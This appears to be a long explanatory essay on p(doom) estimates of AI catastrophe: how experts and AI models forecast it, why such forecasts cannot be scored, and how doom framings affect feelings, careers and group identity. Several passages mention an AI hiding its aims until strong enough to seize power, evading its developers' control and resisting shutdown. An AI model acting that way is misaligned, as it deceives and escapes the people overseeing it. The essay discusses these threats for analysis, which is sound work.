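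McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They asked the interviewees to build simple diagrams of how one event would change the probability of the next, and the exercise produced 75 forecasting questions. Looking for such questions is probably the most useful response to a disagreement of this kind, even if the answers are slow to arrive.

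### Knowledge, or who chooses to study the subject

People may still disagree after months of argument because they started with different knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Although the paper's title mentions P(doom), Field reports agreement with these statements, not probabilities.

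The answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

People with the first view usually knew fewer AI safety terms. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Another term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but the body of the paper shows that 21% is the share who knew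 it well or fairly well.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may read about it and learn the terms by doing so.

Several things favour the rival explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme that also supported the study. If these researchers scored two points above everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, which is a guess, they alone could produce most of the correlation.

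Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, chosen at random from four. Three warned about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of them changed opinions much. This is consistent with knowledge having little effect, but the test was weak because the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people got that far.

The AI Impacts survey is a better test because it is much larger. Researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of 5%, though their estimates should have been lower if ignorance made people complacent. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, and either explanation could account for a difference that small.

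Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could just as well argue that concern comes from not knowing how the technology works. On this evidence, self-selection seems the more likely explanation for most of the pattern. An experiment that randomly assigned researchers to a full course on AI safety could settle the question.

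### What the two sides disagree about

People could also disagree because they value different things, in which case more evidence wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied this in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to split what guests said into conclusions and premises, and to label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

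The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When a pessimistic conclusion was paired with an optimistic one from another speaker, the two contradicted each other in 82% of cases. The figure was 37% for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists often address different questions about jobs and relationships, but they usually disagree directly about existential risk.

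The disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose published estimates are at opposite extremes, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technology, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug.

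This supports the view that p(doom) estimates carry information, since people who disagree about causes disagree about the world. But one podcaster chose the guests, and the arguments they gave may not be the ones that convinced them. The language models had to supply at least one missing premise in about three-quarters of all the arguments in the interviews, on any subject. Values were the type of premise that speakers most often left unstated, so they may matter more than they appear to in the transcripts.

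### Smaller and nearer catastrophes

Some researchers now ask about events that are easier to define than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a team at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual.

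This study sets a much lower bar for catastrophe than the others, which helps explain why its results sound far worse. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a level of damage that Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded. The 18 figures are also hard to combine. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they all came from the same underlying events, it could be as low as 10%. The method doesn't show which is closer. The experts' estimates also aren't independent of one another, because the experts saw summaries of each other's answers.

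The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much higher threshold, the death of at least a tenth of the world's population. It asked a standing panel of experts about this in May and June 2026. In September it asked four of the most capable AI models a similar question for a new dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives both sets of medians.

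| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | Expert panel | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The experts attribute about half of the danger to AI, and the models about two-thirds or more. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Harford, writing soon after the launch, gave the AIRO forecast for 2050 as below 5% instead of 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models search the web and produce new forecasts every week, so he may have seen a later run. If so, the estimate for an event decades away fell by at least a sixth within weeks.

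The institute trusts the models mainly because one of them matched superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions in July 2026. This shows that a model can do well on questions whose answers can be checked. AIRO's long-range forecasts, like the superforecasters' own, rest on a good record on a different kind of question.

Language models' estimates can also agree because the models were trained on much of the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. But the shared training text includes reports of what Hinton, Bengio and the surveyed researchers think, so the 241 answers may be closer to one estimate than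 to 241 independent ones, and that estimate may be a rough average of the human estimates.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasters usually prove themselves by setting a deadline and waiting to see whether they were right. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

Waiting longer won't make it possible to score forecasts of human extinction fairly, because if extinction happens, nobody will be left to give the pessimists credit. Anyone able to check the forecasts will find that it hasn't happened, so the lowest forecast will always have the best score. Under the Brier score, which squares the error so that lower is better, a forecast of 20% would score 0.04 and a forecast of 0.1% would score 0.000001, even if the true risk had been 50% and people had been lucky. Betting fails too, because nobody can collect on a bet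 that humanity will die out.

People also learn little from humanity's continued survival. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, and another gives almost none. The first forecaster would still give humanity about a 98.6% chance of surviving the next five years. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right would, after five years without extinction, give the second forecaster a 50.4% chance of being right.

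One way around this is to score the same people on questions that can be resolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for five benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate, so people who worry about AI can still judge its progress well. But benchmarks test only forecasts of how capable AI will become, not of whether it will cause a catastrophe. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every benchmark score for the next five years and still disagree about whether people can control the resulting AI.

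### How far smaller harms can stand in

AIRO also includes forecasts of much smaller disasters, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford thinks these forecasts might provide some information about the larger risks. Unlike extinction, the smaller disasters would leave people alive to record them.

How much they reveal depends on how quickly disasters become rarer with size. For many natural hazards, the chance of an event at least n times as large is roughly inversely proportional to some power of n. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing at least 100,000 people. A tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is 8,000 times as many. If the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, the chance of at least 800 million deaths is about 0.11%. If it is inversely proportional to the death toll itself, the chance is about 0.001%. To choose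 between them, researchers would need a record of many AI disasters of different sizes.

An AI takeover may not lie on any such curve. A million scams would be little evidence of whether a superintelligence would seize power, because a takeover works differently from a scam. Someone who fears an AI that hides its aims until it is strong enough to win would expect few small disasters before the big one, so a quiet decade wouldn't reassure them. Small disasters could also make a large one less likely by frightening governments into acting. The best stand-ins are therefore events with the same cause as the feared catastrophe, such as an AI evading its developers' control. AIRO forecasts misalignment incidents separately.

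People also have to forecast the small harms competently. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* collects prices from Manifold, a betting site for future events. At the time of writing, traders there put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56% and at least 1,000 people at 55%. These estimates can't both be right, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Fewer than fifteen people had traded on either question. More traders would probably remove the contradiction, and people will eventually find out who was right, which they couldn't do with an extinction market.

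### What a listener can infer

You can infer a good deal about a person from their p(doom). Someone who says 20% probably doubts that people can reliably switch off a dangerous AI, while someone who says 0.1% probably expects time to correct mistakes. Smaller differences mean much less, because changing the format or the question can easily turn a 5% into a 10%. A researcher who says 10% therefore isn't necessarily twice as worried as one who says 5%.

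A p(doom) estimate is less informative about the world. Suppose a listener trusts the two groups in the adversarial collaboration equally, one at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, but many forecasters prefer to average on the log-odds scale, which gives 1.7%. The choice of averaging method alone changes the listener's answer by a factor of about six.

The estimates do count against confidence at either extreme. Many researchers with no special interest in the danger put the risk at several per cent, which is a reason to doubt that it is obviously zero. Superforecasters heard months of argument from worried experts and stayed below 1%, so the case for doom can't be as obvious as some of its supporters think. Someone who knew nothing about AI would learn from these estimates that the question is open and worth investigating.

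A listener can learn more by watching how someone's estimate changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would be involved in a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. The pace of progress will be clear well before anyone can settle whether AI will destroy humanity. If progress goes from slow to rapid, an expert with those views should raise their estimate about twelvefold, and a listener has good reason to ask why if they don't.

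## How the framings bear on feelings and life choices

Having a p(doom) or believing that a good singularity is coming can affect someone's mood and plans, even if other people learn little about the world from a p(doom). The evidence consists of a few surveys, many first-person accounts and some press reports about people who made striking decisions. Of these, only surveys can show how common an effect is, and most of them measure something else.

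### What psychologists have measured

Psychiatrists and psychologists use the term "AI anxiety" for much more than fear of extinction. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, reviewed the research and found that it is not an established diagnosis and that there is little evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms. Jo divides it into five kinds: fear of failing to keep up with the technology, fear of losing one's job or role, distrust of systems nobody can control, unease about machines that seem human, and fear of catastrophe. A translator who is losing clients and a student who expects everyone to die could both have AI anxiety, though they need different help.

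The standard questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has four parts, which cover learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse and unforeseen social effects, and humanlike machines. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* divides AI anxiety in the same way. This division has no category for catastrophe, so a high score can't show that someone fears extinction.

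*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96% of 300 people surveyed in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death related to AI. The researchers used a general questionnaire about death, guilt and meaninglessness, and added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. None of the statements mentions human extinction. Nearly half the respondents also said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT, so many of them were probably describing their feelings about death in general. The study had no comparison group that answered without the added words, which could have shown whether this was the case.

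Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 American adults directly about the singularity and wrote that such studies were "virtually nonexistent". On average, respondents reported slightly more fear of the singularity (3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5) than positive feelings about it (2.61). People with positive feelings about the singularity tended to like AI in general (a correlation of 0.57), and people who feared it tended to dislike AI, though less strongly (−0.30). But when the researchers put both feelings into one statistical model, greater fear went with a more favourable view of AI, and this change of direction makes the result a poor basis for saying how fear affects people.

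Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* has p(doom) in its title, but the study didn't ask for probabilities. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that they asked 402 Americans in June 2023 how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most disagreed. Lonelier people, and people more prone to negative emotions, tended to view AI's effects less favourably. AI has changed a great deal in the more than three years since the survey.

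Online posts show more of what people feel, but they come from people who chose to write about it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Fear was concentrated in posts about technical risk and loss of control. About 12% of the posts sorted by theme were about alignment and existential risk, and many more were about compulsive chatbot use and attempts to stop. Software inferred the emotions from the wording, so the study can't show how long anyone's fear lasted or whether it disturbed their sleep.

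Some people worry that expecting the end of the world makes people passive. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near and humans would cause it were more likely to support extreme action against global threats, while those who thought God controlled the outcome were less likely to support prevention. Respondents' beliefs about who controlled the end seemed to matter as well as how near they thought it was, which fits Yudkowsky's complaint that a bare p(doom) leaves out what people can do. But the survey covered every kind of apocalypse, and supporting drastic policies in a questionnaire is much easier than changing one's own life.

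### "Death with Dignity"

The best-documented case of a forecast affecting its readers is Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which he posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022 as an announcement of MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that nobody was close to solving alignment, that AI companies would not stop, and that survival was effectively out of reach. He argued that people who aimed only at survival would lose heart, because their chance of success would still round to 0% even if they doubled it. He therefore suggested a goal they could reach, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. One of his examples was that it would be more dignified if somebody had at least warned the company that was about to destroy the world.

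Readers argued about whether this was an April Fool's joke. According to a comment that Yudkowsky approved, the title and one answer near the end were jokes, and the rest was serious.

Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one "bit" of dignity, however poor the odds were. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, one such project raises it only to 0.2%, which hardly feels worth a career. But ten such projects, worth ten bits, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the chance of survival to just over 50%. Counting in bits therefore lets people see progress that they couldn't see in percentages. It also explains his remark that with enough dignity humanity might not die at all, though he told readers not to set their hearts on that.

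Log-odds are a misleading measure of good done. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves about eight million lives in expectation, while raising it from 33% to 50%, an equal step in log-odds, saves about 1.4 billion. Yudkowsky seems to have understood this, since he wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort then made the most difference. By the time he wrote this, he had partly burned himself out and was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

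Yudkowsky also meant "dignity" to stop frightened people from fooling themselves. Someone who can't bear the odds may assume that one unlikely thing will go right and plan for that world. When more bad news comes, they make another assumption. After three assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Yudkowsky also warned against lying to the public and against desperate, unethical schemes. He argued that such schemes would almost certainly fail, so the people who tried them would have done harm and everyone would die anyway.

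### How readers took it

The essay drew more than 500 comments, and readers disagreed sharply. One said it had brought them to tears, and guessed that the idea of doom badly hurt 10–40% of AI safety researchers. Another said they felt they were going crazy when they saw people vote for it. In a popular reply, one commenter rejected the whole attitude with an expletive. They thought that aiming for dignity amounted to giving up, and doubted they would fight nearly as hard for it as for a future they wanted.

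Other readers found new motivation. One had assumed that experts were handling the problem. After learning from the essay that the experts had no workable plan, this reader set aside four days to find out whether they could contribute. Another decided that they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. A third thought it was healthy to stop pretending that a plan would work, and found life more joyful with fewer illusions.

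These comments show that the essay affected people in opposite ways, but not how many people it affected, because indifferent readers had little reason to comment. Nobody checked on the volunteer after the four days.

Soon afterwards, a LessWrong member, landfish, proposed a different name for the same strategy in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a losing player's "outs" are the unlikely draws that could still win the game, and a good player plans for them. landfish thought "dying with dignity" suggested a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, while a player looking for outs is still trying to win. The day before the post, a leading alignment researcher had told landfish that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation.

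Commenters objected that card players know which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways that humanity might survive. People who think they have found the only way out may take reckless risks for it. One commenter defended "dignity", arguing that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem hopeless. In reply, landfish was very confident that the original phrase was bad for landfish personally, but not that the new one would suit most people.

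In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development. It continued its work, with public communication and policy as its new priority.

### Avoiding the question

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people react badly to warnings of extinction from AI partly because they avoid reminders of their own death. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote in October 2026 that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject for another reason, a fear of the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his grandson, then one and a half, in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

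He had once treated Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* the same way. Someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it and went on eating meat. Years later he cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about animal welfare too.

Much the same happened with AI. Jacob Tsimerman asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and he agreed although he was less worried than Tsimerman. He decided to study the question properly only after that. He had been avoiding Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but when another mathematician gave him a copy, he finished it within 24 hours. In both cases, he first made a small commitment for another reason, and what he cared about changed afterwards.

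One candid account can't show how common this kind of avoidance is, but it suggests that some people who say they haven't thought about AI risk may be avoiding the subject because they suspect the arguments are good.

### Leaving mathematics

Tsimerman gave up mathematical research after winning his medal. Gowers explains that Tsimerman did so because he was very worried about the dangers of AI and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

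Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes a man who practised competition problems for five hours a day as a boy and who loves being the first to solve something. In July he told the magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had already written on social media that many people might not want to do mathematics any more if machines took over the problem solving.

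BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that Tsimerman is leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI and considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) announces an interview in which he discussed the move, and says he is joining the company's safety team.

The mathematician might have left his field even if he had not feared AI, because he loved mathematics mainly for the contest. He was also unusually free to choose, since he had just won the biggest prize available to him and could expect job offers.

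His expectations affect other people's choices too. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears he would be preparing them for a career that may not exist. This spares them several wasted years if he is right, but if he is wrong, some will have missed the chance to work with one of the best mathematicians of his generation.

### Work, savings and children

Less famous people describe similar choices. One reader of "Death with Dignity", who had a well-paid job and gave money to charity, had come to expect that everyone they loved would die soon. The reader was considering leaving the job to work on preventing a catastrophe, but thought they might go into art instead if the chance of success turned out to be literally zero.

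Optimism can change careers too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. People usually fear that despair will have this effect. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, also became more optimistic, cutting his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

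People who hope for a good singularity have been reorganising their lives around it for longer than pessimists have around doom. Kurzweil followed a health regime meant to keep him alive until it came, and Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring it about. Hope also keeps some pessimists going. Landfish wrote that thinking about a glorious future for humanity helped them get up each morning, even though they thought it unlikely. A reader replied to Yudkowsky that they were rather happy to be living at a time when they might see a utopia.

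Arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much a p(doom) should affect saving. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, slightly below Evan Hubinger's estimate, is about 1% a year. Savings are useless to someone who dies before they can spend them, so this risk makes saving less attractive, about as much as a one-point fall in the annual return would. Few people would stop paying into a pension for that reason. At 90% within a decade, the risk is about 21% a year, and hardly any investment could make up for it. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and spends all their savings is therefore going much further than it justifies, unless they also expect AI to make everyone so rich that savings won't matter.

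Climate researchers have asked people about such choices much more directly. *Hope and Fear* cites a 2021 survey of young people in ten countries, in which 45% said that their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives and 39% were hesitant to have children because of climate change. None of the AI surveys described above measured either. The climate figures don't show how people would answer about AI, because young people have heard about climate change throughout their lives and many have already lived through fires or floods.

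### Advice on coping

Jo recommends established treatments for anxiety, including cognitive and behavioural methods and therapy that helps people find meaning. Jo also recommends that clinicians check whether patients are using chatbots for reassurance in place of other people. Another suggestion is to teach people how AI works, since those who understand it better tend to be less anxious about it. That may help someone who fears new software at work, but it seems less likely to help someone who fears extinction, because in Field's survey the people who knew the most AI safety terms were usually more worried.

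Jo also asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the real threat. This is close to impossible for extinction from AI, because respected researchers disagree so widely about the risk. A clinician can more easily judge how the fear affects the patient, for instance whether they have stopped sleeping, avoid friends or can no longer work.

People in the AI safety community give one another conflicting advice about how to handle their feelings. Some recommend "detaching the grim-o-meter", which means no longer letting your mood follow your estimate of humanity's chances. Others think people should feel the emotions that fit the situation. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought either approach could go too far, and advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked. Yudkowsky suggested having any breakdown in private or with a trusted friend. Community members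 later compiled a list of mental health resources.

A climate activist who commented on the essay gave the most practical advice. Burnout had become a main threat to the activist's movement, so its members began to treat mental health as a problem they could solve. They asked one another which tasks drained them, which gave them energy, and what would have to change for them to keep going for another ten years. The activist said this was working, and that people could have the kind of hope that leads to action without being optimistic.

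### Whether the framing causes the feeling

A person who reads about p(doom) and feels anxious may be reacting to how the risk was presented. They may also have been anxious already and drawn to the subject for that reason, or they may be responding sensibly to what AI can now do.

"Death with Dignity" offers some evidence that presentation affects how people feel. Landfish thought that Yudkowsky's strategy and "playing to your outs" were identical, yet found the first depressing and the second motivating. The wording seems to have made the difference, at least for Landfish. Many others also learned from the essay that the best-known researcher in their circle had almost no hope, and their distress could have come from that rather than from the word "dying".

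Hearing the case for doom can change people's estimates. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he co-wrote, reports that the median estimate among 89 attendees rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The questions assumed that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and some people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The survey also didn't ask how anyone felt, and people can raise their estimates without becoming more distressed.

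Guingrich and Graziano found that lonelier and more neurotic respondents took a darker view of AI, which fits the idea that anxious people are drawn to the framing. But such people would probably take a darker view of many things. Because the study questioned people only once, it also can't show whether their temperament came before their opinion of AI.

The evidence about AI itself probably explains much of Tsimerman's decision. Early in 2026, AI systems began to prove increasingly difficult results, and in May OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, was good enough for a leading journal. Tsimerman changed his plans while this was happening in his own field, where he could judge the results himself. Gowers also mentions being disturbed by the details of a recent security incident involving AI.

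None of these studies isolates the effect of either framing on feelings or life choices. Researchers could do so by presenting the same facts about AI to different people as, for example, a percentage, a story about a singularity or a list of things governments could do, and then measuring their anxiety, sleep and plans over several months. Experiments on a related question show that part of this is feasible. Political scientists showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI, some catastrophic and some about present harms, according to the University of Zurich. Huber reports that people who read the catastrophic headlines were still aware of AI's present harms. The researchers were studying which risks people notice, so the results don't show whether the headlines frightened anyone.

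## How the framings become part of identity

People who change careers because of a forecast often change their friends and colleagues too. The forecast can then become part of how they describe themselves, and anyone who stops believing it may lose touch with some of their new friends and colleagues.

### A number as a star sign

Yudkowsky's last objection to p(doom) is social. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he describes AGI timelines as a "marker of personal identity" and suggests that p(doom) fills the same psychological role. He thinks people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

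People can use a p(doom) the way they use a star sign at a party, to guess from one answer what someone is like and whether the two of them will get on. If a stranger says "90%", listeners can put them in a camp before hearing any reasons. Yudkowsky complains that this puts pressure on people's thinking, when a p(doom) should come at the very end, after someone has considered questions such as how hard alignment is. Someone whom everyone already knows as a 90% person has a motive to look for flaws when they read about a promising safety technique.

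Isaac King makes a similar complaint in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. He calls the term a shibboleth, a word that shows which group a speaker belongs to, and thinks many people give a high number to signal that they belong. He also recalls a Twitter post, which he couldn't find again, saying that people whose p(doom) was too low could no longer join the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". The post was presumably a joke. It suggests that somebody had noticed pressure to give a high number, but it doesn't show that the pressure was strong.

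One commenter answered that the belief itself, that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, is a far stronger shibboleth than the term. King disagreed because he thinks most people react more to phrases than to ideas. He gave the example of Republicans who accept drug legalization when someone describes it in right-wing language. Another participant doesn't call themselves an effective altruist, because they associate the movement with atheism, but very much wants to slow down AGI. So a label can put off someone who agrees with the idea behind it. The first commenter still has a point, because someone who avoids the term but says that AI will probably kill everyone is just as easy to recognize as part of the group.

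### How a group can drift

People are easier to rank by p(doom) than by their views on alignment. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread noticed that people with a high p(doom) often say that people with a low one should be ignored, and vice versa. The commenter called this "evaporative cooling". As hot coffee evaporates, its fastest molecules escape and the rest cools. Similarly, when the members who agree least with a group leave, those who remain are more extreme on average.

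Suppose ten friends have p(doom)s of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and anyone at least 30 points below the group's average feels unwelcome and leaves. The average starts at 45.5%.

| Who leaves | Average of those who stay |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody yet | 45.5% |
| The people at 5% and 10% | 55% |
| The person at 20% | 60% |
| The person at 30% | 65% |

The average has risen by almost 20 points, although nobody has changed their mind. The average among optimists can fall in the same way if the most worried people leave.

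By this stage, changing your mind is socially difficult. If a person whose p(doom) is 40% reads something reassuring and drops to 20%, they are now more than 40 points below their friends' average. They can keep quiet, argue with everyone or leave. Disagreeing is harder if the same friends also decide who gets a job or a grant. Those who stay hear mostly from one another, so they are more likely to count the same evidence twice.

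This is only a model, and real groups also have reasons to keep people who disagree. LessWrong gives some evidence of this, since its members argued for years with Tim Tyler, the sceptic who first wrote "p(doom)", and several openly attacked "Death with Dignity".

### Doomers, accelerationists and the people in between

"Doomer" is an older word for someone who expects civilization to collapse, and it sounds like "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss their elders. In arguments about AI, people use it for their opponents more often than for themselves. Accelerationists mostly chose their own name. "E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism, and supporters put it in their social media profiles. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

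People don't agree on who counts as a doomer. Some reserve the word for those with a p(doom) above about 80%, while others use it for anyone who takes the danger seriously. The looser definition includes Dario Amodei, who runs one of the world's leading AI companies.

King objects to the label because it makes very different people look like a single group, which critics can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. The investor Paul Graham raises a more general objection in his essay *Keep Your Identity Small*, where he says that people can't argue fruitfully about something that has become part of their identity, which is why discussions of politics and religion are so often unproductive. On this view, saying "I'm a doomer" instead of "I think doom is 80% likely, given what I've read" makes a belief sound like a permanent trait rather than something new evidence could change.

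The label "doomer" has some advantages. It is much shorter than "person who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe", and people who apply it to themselves make it less of an insult, as rationalists have done with "rats". Liron Shapira put "doom" in the name of his show, and Scott Alexander half accepted the label when he explained why he was not as much of a doomer as some people.

Others have coined names for positions in the middle. Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for "defensive". He wants people to speed up defensive technologies, such as protections against pandemics and hacking, and to be more careful with the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology", meaning that it will change the world gradually, as electricity did. "AI pessimist" is a plainer substitute for "doomer". "D/acc" and "normal technology" are more informative than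 "doomer" because they describe what someone would do or how they think AI will develop. But any of these terms could also become a marker of identity, as "d/acc" already seems to have done.

The camps are closer socially than their insults suggest. Andrew Marantz, who reported on the AI safety scene in Berkeley for the *New Yorker* in March 2024, wrote that the two sides can look like branches of the same tribe from a distance, because both are convinced that AI matters more than anything else. Their ideas also overlap, according to Torres and an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, because both sides expect a singularity. Someone who doubts that a singularity will happen may think the two camps have more in common with each other than with everyone else.

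### The charge that rationalists are a cult

Critics of the rationalist community sometimes call it a cult. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article in the magazine *Asterisk* by Brennan, a member of the community, is the most useful investigation. It starts from the observation that the community had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people with connections to such groups, and others who knew the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and the father of a child's best friend. These connections gave Brennan unusual access, but they also make it harder to be impartial.

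Brennan concludes that the community as a whole works remarkably well but that a few groups within it have gone badly wrong. One was Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader had a great deal of control over its members. Another was Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of its researchers came to believe in demons, and rival factions fought each other with occult rituals. The third and most notorious is a loose group of vegan anarchists whom outsiders call the Zizians.

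Fear of AI is only part of the explanation. Yudkowsky's early essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, seem to promise that a reader can learn to think better than almost anyone and help decide the future of humanity. According to Brennan, this promise appeals most to people with serious problems, such as mental illness, unemployment or families who have cut them off. These people also find it hardest to leave a bad group.

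AI makes this worse because the stakes seem so high. If humanity is about to die out, it can be hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist, but few people have the skills to work on AI safety. Someone who thinks their depression is stopping them from helping to prevent extinction may do almost anything to cure it. In some groups, this led to ten-hour conversations about members' minds and motives. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that believing in such stakes can make something as small as a quarrel about the washing-up feel as serious as a gunfight with the police.

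Mike Blume's story shows that the same belief can also help people. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed by reminding himself that the whole future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, found work and recovered, and now donates to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan thinks that groups like his went well because their members had practical tasks, such as learning to drive, at which they could clearly succeed or fail. But people who were already recovering may also have found it easier to take on practical tasks.

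Isolation makes it hard for members to notice that something is wrong. When a member of Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several followers what they thought. If three agreed with the objection and one didn't, he sent that one to talk to the objector, who never learned that the other three agreed.

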